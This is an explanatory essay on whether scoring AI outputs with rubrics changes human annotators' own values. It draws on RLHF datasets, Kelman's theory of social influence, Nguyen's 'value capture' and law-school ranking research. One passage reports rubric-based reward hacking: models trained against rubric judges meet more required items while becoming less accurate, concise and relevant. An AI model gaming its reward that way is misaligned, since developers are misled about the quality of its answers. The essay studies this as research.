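# Do rating rubrics reshape the values of human feedback annotators?

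## How do annotators use rubrics to score AI outputs?

Human feedback annotators judge an AI system's outputs so that its developers can use the judgments to train or test it. Annotators, most of whom are paid, read a request to a chatbot and one or more answers, then record which answer is better or how good each one is. Developers treat the results as evidence of what people want from the system. In most projects, annotators follow a rubric rather than relying on taste alone. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an output, often with scales or weights. Rubrics come from education, where examiners use them to mark student work.

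A rubric makes scores from different annotators comparable by limiting the criteria they use. An annotator may spend weeks recording only whether answers are accurate, complete and clear. This work might change what annotators themselves regard as a good answer, or only what they write down while the task requires it.

### From judgments to a changed model

Most current practice descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT from GPT-3, a language model. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. GPT-3 wrote fluently but often failed to do what users asked.

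Contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the requests that users type in), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Training pushes the winner's number above the loser's by reducing this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

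loss = −log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) )

Here r is the reward, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns a difference z into a probability. If two answers get the same reward, the model predicts that a contractor would choose each half the time. If one answer's reward is one point higher, the model predicts that a contractor would choose that answer 73% of the time.

In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored each answer without human judges. A reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers that scored well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained by imitation. Human judgment therefore reached the final system indirectly, through a reward model that extended the contractors' rankings to answers they had not seen. Even so, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with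 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A separate group who had produced none of the training data showed similar preferences.

For *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each answer on several qualities and trained a reward model to predict the ratings themselves. They combined the predictions into one number for training, 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose these weights because the result best separated good answers from bad ones on a benchmark for reward models, so the weights don't necessarily reflect how much each quality matters to annotators. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, reports that developers commonly train on rankings and often keep ratings as supplementary information.

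### Three forms of rubric

Rubrics differ in how finely they break down quality. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics. Holistic rubrics produce one overall judgment, analytic rubrics produce a separate score for each dimension, and atomic rubrics make every criterion a yes/no question. They regard the holistic kind more as a precursor than as a true rubric, but even a loose written standard gives annotators something to match their judgments to.

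InstructGPT is the usual example of general guidelines. The instructions for its final evaluations explained "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with examples of each. Helpful behavior included writing clearly, not rambling, and "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it." When these criteria conflicted, contractors were to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer, unless the other was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. Beyond that, they were to use their best judgment.

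Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same team did both jobs, so any contractor with a settled order of priorities must have worked against it at some stage. People can evidently apply a standard when asked, so a change in their scores is weak evidence that their values have changed.

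HelpSteer2 shows the second form, a set of attribute scales. Annotators scored every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness and correctness scores correlated at 0.94, up from 0.85 in the dataset's predecessor. Wang and colleagues think this is because newer models nearly always write coherently, so an answer's helpfulness depends on whether it contains factual errors. The correlation would also be high if annotators let one score influence another, so five scales may not yield five separate judgments.

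*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), also from NVIDIA, uses a yes/no checklist. Professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 15 to 60 criteria for each task, then marked answers against them, recording Yes or No with a short justification for each criterion. One finance task concerns a body that raises money for vaccination on the capital markets. One of the task's criteria is whether the answer states that breaching the body's liquidity policy could damage its credit rating. About 63% of the criteria concern reasoning, 34% the retrieval of information, and only 3% style.

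It is easier to agree on a narrow question, such as whether an answer mentions a liquidity policy, than on whether the answer is good. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. When two further experts re-marked a portion of the ProfBench answers, agreement reached a kappa of 0.912, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different measures on different tasks.

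### Two answers and one rubric

A hypothetical example shows what a rubric can leave out. A user asks how to split a large document into parts small enough to email. Answer A gives exact, complete instructions in rather dense prose. Answer B gives shorter instructions, one with a small error, but it also explains, unlike A, that the user doesn't need to split the document because they can send a link to it instead. An annotator scores both answers from 1 to 5 on three weighted criteria.

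| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Completeness | 0.4 | 5 | 3 |
| Clarity | 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
| Weighted score | | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Answer A scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6, and B scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.8. If researchers use this result to train a reward model like InstructGPT's, they keep only the ranking, so the training data don't show that B scored higher on the third criterion. Training then raises the reward for answers like A.

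The scoring contains no mistake, but the outcome depends on a criterion missing from the rubric, which is whether an answer meets the user's real need. Suppose the rubric included it, with a score of 1 for A and 5 for B, and the other weights shrank in proportion. The answers would tie at 4.0 if the new criterion carried a sixth of the total weight, and B would win if it carried more. Under InstructGPT's guidelines, B's remark would count as helpful. On HelpSteer2's scales, an annotator could credit it under helpfulness. On a checklist, it gets no credit unless whoever wrote the checklist foresaw it.

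An annotator can give answer A a 4.6 and answer B a 3.8 and still think B is better. Readers cannot tell from the scores whether she thinks so, or whether she would have thought so before she took the job.

### How developers select, teach and check annotators

OpenAI screened and hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. They then named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs at 75% agreement and a grade of 6. Those hired received training and detailed written instructions, and could ask the researchers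 questions in a shared chat room.

Screening of this sort makes it harder to show later that a rubric changed people, because a contractor whose judgments match the researchers' after six months may have matched them on the first day. The effect of the screening is also uncertain, because the separate group of contractors, whom OpenAI did not screen, agreed with one another slightly more often (77.3%) than the screened team did.

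In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." Raters saw one rule at a time, tried to lead Sparrow into breaking it, and then reported whether it had. In a separate task, they chose the best of several replies. The researchers trained one reward model on the rule judgments and others on the preferences, and rewarded Sparrow for doing well on both.

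Before starting, each rater completed 5 to 10 practice tasks that the researchers had written, and after each one saw the correct answer with an explanation of the expert's choice. For the rating tasks, the researchers also prepared examples whose answer should be obvious to anyone who had understood the instructions, and used data only from raters who got at least 75% of them right. Raters were therefore taught someone else's standard and tested on it, but their tastes still differed. When choosing among three replies, they agreed 67% of the time.

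Some Sparrow raters said, without being asked, that what they wrote for the task did not reflect their own views. After trying to provoke the chatbot, one apologized for the negative things they had written and added, "please note I don't believe those." This comment is about role-play, not scoring, but it shows an annotator doing what a task requires while disowning the content.

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to chat with a model and pick the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, though they did tell them that "lying isn't helpful." The researchers hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. They read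 samples of the workers' dialogues and chose whom to keep based on sophistication and variety, without filtering anyone by agreement. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the early data. The researchers later found that they and the crowdworkers agreed on labels only about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with similar projects.

Of the three projects, Anthropic's comes closest to recording judgments that people made without a rubric. But comparing its workers with OpenAI's or DeepMind's can't isolate the effect of a rubric, because the workers, models and tasks all differed. None of the teams reported what its annotators preferred before they started or after they stopped.

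Quality checks continue after annotators are trained, and they can make annotators seem to agree more than they do. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 annotators, with at least three rating each answer. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 to 0.791. Part of the rise came from clearer guidance on difficult cases, but much of the rest may have come from filtering out disagreement. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best out of as many as five, the vendor dropped annotators who often disagreed with others, and a final filter removed answers on which ratings still diverged. About half of all annotations were left out of the dataset. The rise in agreement therefore doesn't show that any annotators changed their minds, though those who know they can be dropped for disagreeing have a reason to rate more like the others.

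Commercial practice appears to combine these methods. According to Lambert, the developer and a data vendor agree on a long instruction document full of corner cases and priorities. The vendor then delivers judgments in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The first weeks are mostly for calibration, and developers expect to discard more of the data from those weeks than from later ones.

### Who writes and who applies rubrics in 2025 and 2026

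People, often experts, now write the criteria, and language models apply them, which Wang and colleagues attribute to cost and efficacy. For *PRBench* (2025), finance and legal experts wrote yes/no criteria weighted from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults. Experts agreed 93.9% of the time on whether criteria were valid. For *ResearchRubrics* (2025), people both wrote and reviewed 2,593 criteria, because reviewers who only check a model's suggestions may anchor on them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) used one set of rubrics written by generalist annotators, averaging about 10 criteria per prompt, and another written by science and mathematics experts, averaging 18.

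Such rubrics can serve directly as the training signal. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, in which a model judge decides whether each criterion holds. The answer earns the weight of every desirable criterion it meets and every fault it avoids, and dividing the sum by the total weight gives a reward between 0 and 1. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping one model judge for another changed the trained system even when the rubric stayed the same.

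Mahmoud and colleagues also found something like the case of answers A and B in their training runs. After they trained a model on medical and science questions, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete and mentioned more of the required items, but they were less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. All the judges were language models, so the result concerns what rubrics miss and doesn't show how people respond to them.

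Some developers also use language models instead of people to write the rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used them to generate 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from reference answers, to avoid the expense of human annotation. In *ARISE-RL* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), one model created tasks and their rubrics, a second model attempted the tasks, and a model judge scored the attempts. Human experts worked on the rubrics for the accompanying benchmark.

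Unlike the contractors of 2022, annotators who write criteria partly set the standard themselves, though reviewers and guidelines also shape it. ProfBench's reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria that annotators wrote as needing improvement at some stage. Annotators for *LifeSearch* (2026) wrote and weighted 4,014 criteria for everyday and professional research tasks. Their guidelines prioritized objective criteria and allowed unavoidable matters of taste only as optional items.

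Developers still use human rubric scoring when they need reference labels for testing model judges. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built such a reference from 2,458 yes/no decisions on research reports and coding sessions. They tested several professional annotation teams, kept the most accurate one for each domain (each above 90% on a pilot set), trained it further, and had a second group label everything independently. The two sets of labels matched 90.4% of the time. The best models scored 94.7 out of 100 against the final labels on research reports and 89.4 on coding, while the human annotators averaged 94.5 and 90.5. With models this close to people at applying a checklist, developers have little reason to pay for large-scale human scoring, except to produce reference labels or to collect preferences that no checklist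 covers.

In the published projects, annotators spend fairly little time with any one rubric. ProfBench's professionals spent 10 to 20 hours on each task and could contribute at most five tasks, so none can have worked much more than 100 hours, and each task had its own criteria. Peng and colleagues' entire labeling effort took about 500 hours of skilled work. Annotators are more likely to work longer under a single standard at commercial vendors, but little is public about those vendors' methods. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

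## What would count as a change in an annotator's values?

An annotator may score answer A above answer B under a rubric and still prefer B. To learn whether the work has changed her, researchers need her free judgments, made when no rubric is in force and nothing depends on matching one. If the rubric still influences those judgments, this is carry-over from the task. A change in her values is only one possible cause of carry-over.

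### The two answers again

In the emailing example, the rubric gave no credit for answer B's remark that a link would be enough. The missing criterion is meeting the user's real need, here called insight. The scores remain 1 for A and 5 for B.

Suppose the annotator cared a lot about insight and little about completeness before she took the job. The table compares her original weights with the rubric's, and with the weights she would have if the rubric had largely replaced her standard.

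| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Rubric's weights | Her own weights | Her weights after capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Completeness | 5 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Clarity | 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Insight | 1 | 5 | none | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Total for A | | | 4.6 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Total for B | | | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

The weights represent only roughly how strongly each quality influences her, since nobody judges answers to two decimal places. By her own standard, A gets 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.0 and B gets 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.5. If she only complies with the rubric, she records 4.6 for A and 3.8 for B at work but still picks B when she is free to choose. If the rubric has changed her own standard, she records the same scores at work but also picks A when free, because her own standard now gives A 4.4 and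 B 3.9.

Even a free choice can stay the same while the annotator's values change a lot. If her weights move steadily from the old set to the new one, she prefers B until she is three quarters of the way there. Halfway, with the weight on insight down from 0.4 to 0.225, she still prefers B by 4.2 to 3.7. A study that used only lopsided pairs like this one would miss large changes, so studies also need pairs whose answers are nearly equal by people's usual standards.

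### Compliance, identification and internalization

In *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958), the social psychologist Herbert Kelman divided social influence into three processes. In compliance, people accept influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid a penalty. In identification, they accept it to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves. In internalization, they accept it because it fits their own values.

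In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) looked back on this work and tied each process to the conditions under which the new behavior appears. People who comply keep it up only while the other party can observe them, directly or indirectly. People who identify with the other party don't need an observer, but they keep it up only while the relationship is on their minds. People who have internalized a standard apply it whenever the values behind it are relevant, though other considerations can outweigh it.

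A complying annotator follows the rubric because the vendor can drop her. An annotator who identifies with the work thinks of herself as a professional rater and applies the rubric whenever she is in that role, even if nobody checks. An annotator who has internalized the rubric might judge a reply from her bank by the same criteria, without thinking of her job.

Kelman's original experiment separated the three processes by varying the circumstances in which people gave their opinions. Black college freshmen each heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful (able to control rewards and penalties), attractive, credible, or none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker in mind but not watching, and one with neither.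 The change in attitude depended on surveillance for students who had heard the powerful speaker, on having the speaker in mind for those who had heard the attractive one, and on neither for those who had heard the credible one.

Employers can influence annotators in all three ways. They pay annotators and can dismiss them, can make them feel part of a respected team, and can have recognized experts write the rubric. On Kelman's model, annotators are likely to comply when their employer relies on control and leaves them little choice, and to internalize the standard when they trust its source and come to see how it serves goals they already have.

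His doctoral research gives a reason not to confuse the two. Seventh-graders heard a message about comic books that went against their views, then wrote essays on the subject. Students who were strongly instructed to support the message and promised a reward for doing so conformed most, but questionnaires before and after showed that the students with more freedom changed their attitudes most. Writing one school essay is very different from months of paid rating, but if the pattern holds for annotators, strict enforcement could raise agreement with a rubric while making internalization less likely.

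### How a metric can take over a value

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a more specific way for an outside standard to displace a person's own. Value capture has three conditions. First, a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, she is in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified or numerical one. Third, that version, unmodified, comes to dominate her reasoning in the relevant domain. In Nguyen's opening case, a couple on a European vacation skipped the opera and canceled dinners with a friend because they had not yet reached the step goals on their fitness trackers.

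The words "still forming" matter because few people probably have a worked-out view of what makes a chatbot's answer good before someone pays them to rate hundreds. For them, a rubric would save the trouble of developing a standard more than it would replace one. Nguyen counts such shortcuts as value capture too. In a study, a shortcut would look like scattered judgments becoming consistent, rather than one clear preference replacing another.

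Value capture and Kelman's internalization overlap but differ. Kelman holds that people fit an internalized standard into the rest of their values, so they come to use it more flexibly and individually. In value capture, people adopt the standard unchanged. Suppose an annotator learns from the rubric how often small errors leave users stuck, and starts to care more about accuracy, but still makes exceptions for answers like B. Her values have changed through internalization in Kelman's sense, but this is not value capture. Both processes count as internalization in the broader sense of adopting a standard as one's own, so that it also guides free judgments.

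To explain why people let a metric shape their values so deeply, Nguyen starts with their private reasoning. People tend to trust numbers because they are numbers. He suggests that this is partly an effect of cognitive fluency, since psychologists have found that people more readily believe information that is easy to process. Clear criteria also spare people the effort of working out what they want and whether they have achieved it. Nguyen compares this to the pleasure of a game, in which players know exactly what they should be doing and how well they have done. The psychologists he cites studied belief in claims, such as those printed in a more legible font, and Nguyen himself extends their findings to values.

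Metrics also make decisions easier to justify to others, because people who share a metric can explain a decision without explaining their personal reasons for it. An annotator who prefers response A can point to a step missing from response B, while one who prefers B has to argue about what the user really wanted, and a reviewer may see that differently.

Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of capture. In wholesale capture, people come to describe their values differently. For example, someone who took up a career for joy might now say that only the money matters. In application capture, people describe their values as before but apply them using outside criteria. An academic might still claim to care about truth and wisdom, yet judge each article by its citations and the rank of the journal. Nguyen suspects that application capture is just as common, but he does not count cases of either.

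Researchers could detect wholesale capture with a questionnaire about values, but to detect application capture they have to watch what annotators choose. Asked what makes an answer good, an annotator after wholesale capture says "accuracy, completeness and clarity." After application capture, she still says "whether it helps the person who asked," but then prefers answer A because it covers every step.

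Using a proxy, or convenient stand-in for what a person really wants, is not capture, according to Nguyen, as long as the proxy stays under reflective control. A man who wants to feel better in his body may aim at a daily step count, look back after a few months, and drop or adjust the target if it isn't helping. Similarly, an annotator might use the rubric as a checklist when comparing answers for herself, and set it aside when it favors an answer she can see is worse. Her choices would match a captured annotator's for most pairs, but would differ in cases like A and B, where following the rubric defeats its purpose. Nguyen has noticed, though, that many cases of capture begin with such a proxy, and that people later forget the larger goal.

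### Which kind of capture could a rubric produce?

Nguyen's 2026 book, *The Score*, separates value capture from incentives more sharply than the article does. Nguyen says an incentive offers people something they can use to get what they already want, and leaves their core values alone. A parent who works longer hours for bonus pay, for example, may be doing it for the family. By this standard, following a rubric to keep a job isn't evidence for or against value capture. Better evidence would come from annotators who keep following the rubric after the pay and the checks have ended.

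The book also explains how scoring systems bring people to agree by changing what they judge. Judges of a skateboarding contest will disagree about which trick was the most graceful, so organizers can get agreement by scoring the height of a jump instead. The high agreement on yes/no checklists may have a similar cause.

In *Score-Keeping and Convergence*, Jared Henderson quotes the book's warning against "choosing consistency of procedure over sensitivity to the particulars." That choice is often sensible for a developer who needs comparable data from hundreds of people. Nguyen worries about people who keep making it when they don't need to.

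*The Score* also discusses why scores are enjoyable in games and often oppressive at work. Players take up a game's goals for an evening and then drop them, and they can change the rules or play something else. Institutions need everyone to use the same metric in the same way, so individuals can't adjust it. Rubrics are like institutional metrics in that annotators can't change the weights without spoiling the data. But as with a game, annotators can stop caring about the weights at the end of a shift, and the next project may use different ones. Nguyen thinks people have some freedom even with metrics they can't escape. As he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, he will always have to report his citation rates to administrators, but he can choose whether to treat them as information or take them to heart.

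Annotators also differ from the people in Nguyen's examples in whom the scores measure. A fitness tracker scores the person who wears it, and journal rankings scored Nguyen's own career. In an interview excerpted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he recalls becoming so obsessed with moving up the rankings that he wrote philosophy that bored him. A rubric scores the chatbot's answer, while the annotator herself is measured by how often she agrees with experts or other annotators. If any number captures her values, it could be this agreement rate. She would then learn to predict what others will choose, and her free judgments might drift towards the majority view rather than the rubric. A study that measured only movement towards the rubric would miss this.

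Application capture seems the most plausible form. It affects the practical criteria people use to decide whether an answer is good, and rubrics supply such criteria. Rubrics don't require annotators to stop caring about users, and most present their criteria as an account of what helps users. Wholesale capture would require annotators to give up or forget the larger aim of helping users. Any capture would probably also be narrow at first, limited to chatbot answers or to the kinds of request the annotator has rated.

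### Other reasons for changed ratings

Suppose the annotator does pick A over B when free, after months of work. Her values may still be what they were.

She may have become better at finding errors. Practice in checking facts could lead her to mark B lower for accuracy, even if accuracy matters to her no more than before. Skill can't fully explain the change with this pair, because even if she gave B a 1 for accuracy, its total by her old weights would be 3.6, still ahead of A's 3.0. In closer pairs, a newly noticed error could easily reverse her choice.

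A shift in attention is harder to rule out. After weeks of looking for mistakes and omissions, she may overlook the remark about the link. B's insight score then drops from 5 to 1, and its total falls to 2.9, just behind A. Her weights haven't changed, but she makes the same choice as a captured annotator. Pointing out the remark would help distinguish the two explanations. If she returns to B, she had overlooked it, but if she takes it in and still prefers A, her weights have more likely changed. The two explanations overlap, because people's values partly determine what they attend to. Nguyen expects captured people to give little energy to whatever falls outside the metric, so inattention may itself be a symptom of capture.

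Habit could also produce the same choice. Someone who has begun every task by counting the steps in an answer may do so whenever she sees two answers side by side. This resembles application capture, since in both cases she applies a criterion without reconsidering it. But a mere habit should weaken when the items look unfamiliar, she has time to reflect, or she has not done the task for a while.

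Tired annotators guess more often and rely more on quick cues such as length. Guessing pulls any group's choices towards an even split. If a group initially agrees with the rubric in 40% of pairs, guessing alone will raise that figure, making it look as though the annotators' values are moving towards the rubric. Guessing can't raise the figure above 50%, but relying on a cue that happens to match the rubric could.

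Finally, she may use the scale differently. If she becomes stricter, she might give A a 2.5 and B a 4.0 instead of 3.0 and 4.5, with the same preference as before. Statistical models of rater drift, a systematic change over time in how a person scores comparable items, are meant to estimate such shifts, but asking her which answer is better avoids the problem. Scores on single criteria remain hard to interpret. If she stops using the ends of the insight scale and gives A a 2 and B a 4, B's overall lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.7, as it could if she cared less about insight.

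### An experiment that could tell them apart

Ratings from working annotators can't separate these explanations, because annotators gain practice, get tired and use the rubric over the same period. A randomized experiment could separate most of the explanations.

The researchers would recruit people who have never done annotation and ask each of them for free judgments on pairs of answers. Many of the pairs would resemble A and B, where the rubric favors one answer and most untrained people favor the other. The researchers would measure how often people side with the rubric on those pairs. They would then randomly assign people to work with or without the rubric. Both groups would rate the same answers for the same hours and pay over several months, but the control group would record only which answer they think is better. A third group could use a rubric that rewards insight. If each rubric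 moved free judgments in its own direction, a general effect of scoring by criteria could not explain both results.

After the work ends, everyone makes free judgments again, on fresh pairs. Here is how the result might look, with invented figures.

| Group | Sided with the rubric before | Sided with the rubric after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated with the rubric | 40% | 58% | +18 points |
| Rated without it | 41% | 47% | +6 points |

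Researchers who followed only the rubric group would report an effect of 18 points. But the control group also moved 6 points, perhaps through practice, boredom or long exposure to chatbot prose. The estimated effect of the rubric is therefore 18 − 6 = 12 points. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which random assignment makes reasonable as long as few people leave. If annotators who dislike the rubric quit, those who remain will seem to have adopted its values.

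The precision of the 12-point estimate depends on the number of people. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 20 points. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the effect is 20 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 2.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5 to 17.5. With a team the size of InstructGPT's, split into two groups of 20, the interval would run from just below zero to about 24, which includes the possibility of no effect.

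The average also doesn't show how the change was distributed among annotators. An average shift of 12 points could mean that everyone in the rubric group shifted by 12 points, in which case the rubric would be one influence among several, short of the domination that Nguyen requires. It could also mean that a fifth of them shifted by 60 points and the rest not at all, in which case a minority would look captured.

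To find out what kind of change it is, the researchers would vary the circumstances of the later judgments, much as Kelman did. They would collect some soon after the work ends, in a survey that carries the employer's name. They would collect others months later, through an organization with no visible connection to the job, without mentioning annotation. If the 12 points appear only in the employer's survey, compliance or identification probably explains them. If they fade over the months wherever the researchers ask, habit becomes more likely, though people can also lose a value. If they disappear once someone points out what each answer contains, the rubric has mainly changed what people notice.

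Annotators could then judge new kinds of item to show how far a lasting change extends. People who had rated technical instructions could judge travel advice, replies to a grieving friend, or student essays. In a later experiment, Kelman found that people who had accepted a message because of their own values generalized their new attitudes to other issues more readily than people who had accepted it because of the groups that supported it. An annotator who prefers more complete answers only when they concern software may have learned something about software instructions. If she also comes to prefer more complete letters of condolence, the rubric has changed her judgment well outside the work it was written for.

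## Why might using a measure change the person who uses it?

An experiment could show that months of work with a rubric changed how an annotator judges without it, but it would not explain why. Most of the proposed explanations come from sociologists who study rankings and other public measures. They use the term "reactivity" for the way people change because someone measures, observes or evaluates them. Much of their evidence concerns universities, where a published ranking can affect who applies, who donates and who keeps a job.

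### What a common scale does to differences

*Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines commensuration as comparing different things by a common metric. One law school may train corporate lawyers while another serves a poor neighborhood. People can admire both without deciding which is better, because the schools differ in kind. Once someone gives the first school 74 points and the second 69, the difference becomes one of amount, and the first counts as better.

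In 2014, the *U.S. News & World Report* law school ranking gave reputation a weight of 40%, selectivity 25%, graduates' success in finding jobs 20%, and faculty resources 15%, according to *A theoretical framework for explaining the paradox of university rankings* (Kaidesoja, 2022). Suppose a law school scores 70, 60, 85 and 60 on these. Leaving aside some rescaling, its total is 0.4 × 70 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.15 × 60 = 69. If it moves scholarship money from poor applicants to those with high test scores, and its selectivity score rises to 80, the total becomes 74. If it then closes its free legal clinic, the total stays at 74.

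The weights act as exchange rates. Ten points of selectivity are worth as much as 6.25 points of reputation, and the clinic is worth nothing. Reviewing this research, Gerdin and Englund observe in *Contesting commensuration* (2019) that a shared metric makes whatever doesn't fit it irrelevant. A metric can also make trivial differences look important. Espeland and Sauder report in *Rating the rankings* (2009) that a tenth of a point on one criterion can change a school's overall rank or tier.

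The rubric in the emailing example has exchange rates too. A point of accuracy is worth two points of clarity, and answer B's remark about sending a link is worth nothing. An annotator who scores hundreds of answers gets a lot of practice trading accuracy against clarity, but none trading either against insight. This practice could change her judgment even without any reward for changing it. That is only a hypothesis about annotators, but research on law schools offers some indirect evidence.

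### How law schools responded to their rank

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder began studying law schools when the rankings were fairly new. Espeland recalls in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) that long-serving staff could still describe what the schools had been like before. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) drew on 136 interviews and explained the schools' behavior by two mechanisms. These are commensuration, which turns different qualities into amounts on a shared scale, and the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a rank and thereby make it truer. A school that slips a few places for no good reason may lose strong applicants and donations, and then slip further as a result. Some schools reinforced this effect by using past ranks to divide up their budgets.

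In their 2009 article, the sociologists Espeland and Sauder give examples of how schools redistributed resources, redefined jobs and gamed the formula. Many schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on brochures for people at other schools who might fill out the magazine's reputation survey. They increased scholarships for high test scores and cut those for financial need. Career services staff spent more time tracking down every graduate's job status and less time counseling. Some staff felt torn over whether to tell a student to take the first job offered so that she would count as employed when the statistics were due. As for gaming, one college gave new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher in exchange for a $1 donation, to raise the share of alumni who gave. Some schools temporarily moved admitted students with lower test scores to part-time or night programs to look more selective.

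All of this could happen without any dean changing her mind about what makes a good law school. Nguyen interprets the schools' behavior as a response to perverse incentives, and the interviews mostly support this. Administrators said they would rather have spent the brochure money on salaries, scholarships or new programs. One dean recycled other schools' brochures unopened. In the 2021 conversation, Espeland traces part of the deans' anxiety to a feeling that they might know what was best for the school but couldn't do it. They would not feel this conflict if they had fully adopted the ranking's standard.

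Gaming is harder to interpret. It suggests that administrators did not take the formula for an accurate measure of quality, since a sandwich voucher obviously doesn't improve an education. But they may still have begun to want a high rank for its own sake, because someone who cared only about the rank would game it too. Espeland (2016) later drew a related distinction between two ways in which numbers change people. One is reverse engineering, a strategic response in which people work back from a formula to see what would raise the score. The other is emotional attachment to the number, which is not strategic. Attachment is closer to a change of values, although a low grade can also hurt someone who thinks the grading is foolish.

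Institutions can also change because their staff are replaced. Sauder recalls that associate deans knew of colleagues who had lost their jobs over poor numbers, and that people good at managing numbers were taking over these positions. Espeland adds that law schools asked candidates for dean how they would handle the rankings. After enough such hiring, a school's leadership would seem to have internalized the ranking even if no individual had. Annotation vendors that drop people for disagreeing could create the same false impression.

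Sauder also suspects that newer deans, who have never worked without rankings, may question them less. Ossandón and colleagues leave this open, and Sauder calls it "an empirical question." If he is right, rankings may have had more influence on people who had no earlier standard to defend. Many new annotators probably have no earlier standard either.

### Applicants who chose by rank

Deans had to respond to the ranking because applicants did. Espeland and Sauder's book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) covers both groups. According to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, the book draws on more than 200 in-depth interviews with law students, deans and other administrators, and on extensive observation.

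In Nguyen's retelling, students used to learn about law schools by reading about their missions, talking to people and visiting. Since schools pursued different aims, choosing one made students think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. The two sociologists studied online discussions among applicants and found that after the magazine began ranking the schools, rank came to dominate most applicants' choices. Some applicants were responding to incentives, because employers look at rank too. But a majority seemed to care about rank directly, and assumed the aim was to get into the "best" school on the list. Nguyen considers this a clear example of value capture.

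One second-year student told Espeland and Sauder that a law school's prestige helps at every stage of a career. When they asked how he defined "prestigious," he answered, "U.S. News & World Report. It's the only way to go." He may have been right, because prestige is whatever other people think of a school, and if employers and classmates all read the same list, the list is a good measure of it. He also wanted prestige for his career, so his answer is weak evidence that he had let the magazine replace his own standard.

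A whole market could behave like this. Law school applicants might all think rank is a poor guide to the teaching but expect employers to hire by it. Employers might have the same doubts but expect the ablest students to go to highly ranked schools. Everyone would then follow the ranking without changing their idea of a good legal education.

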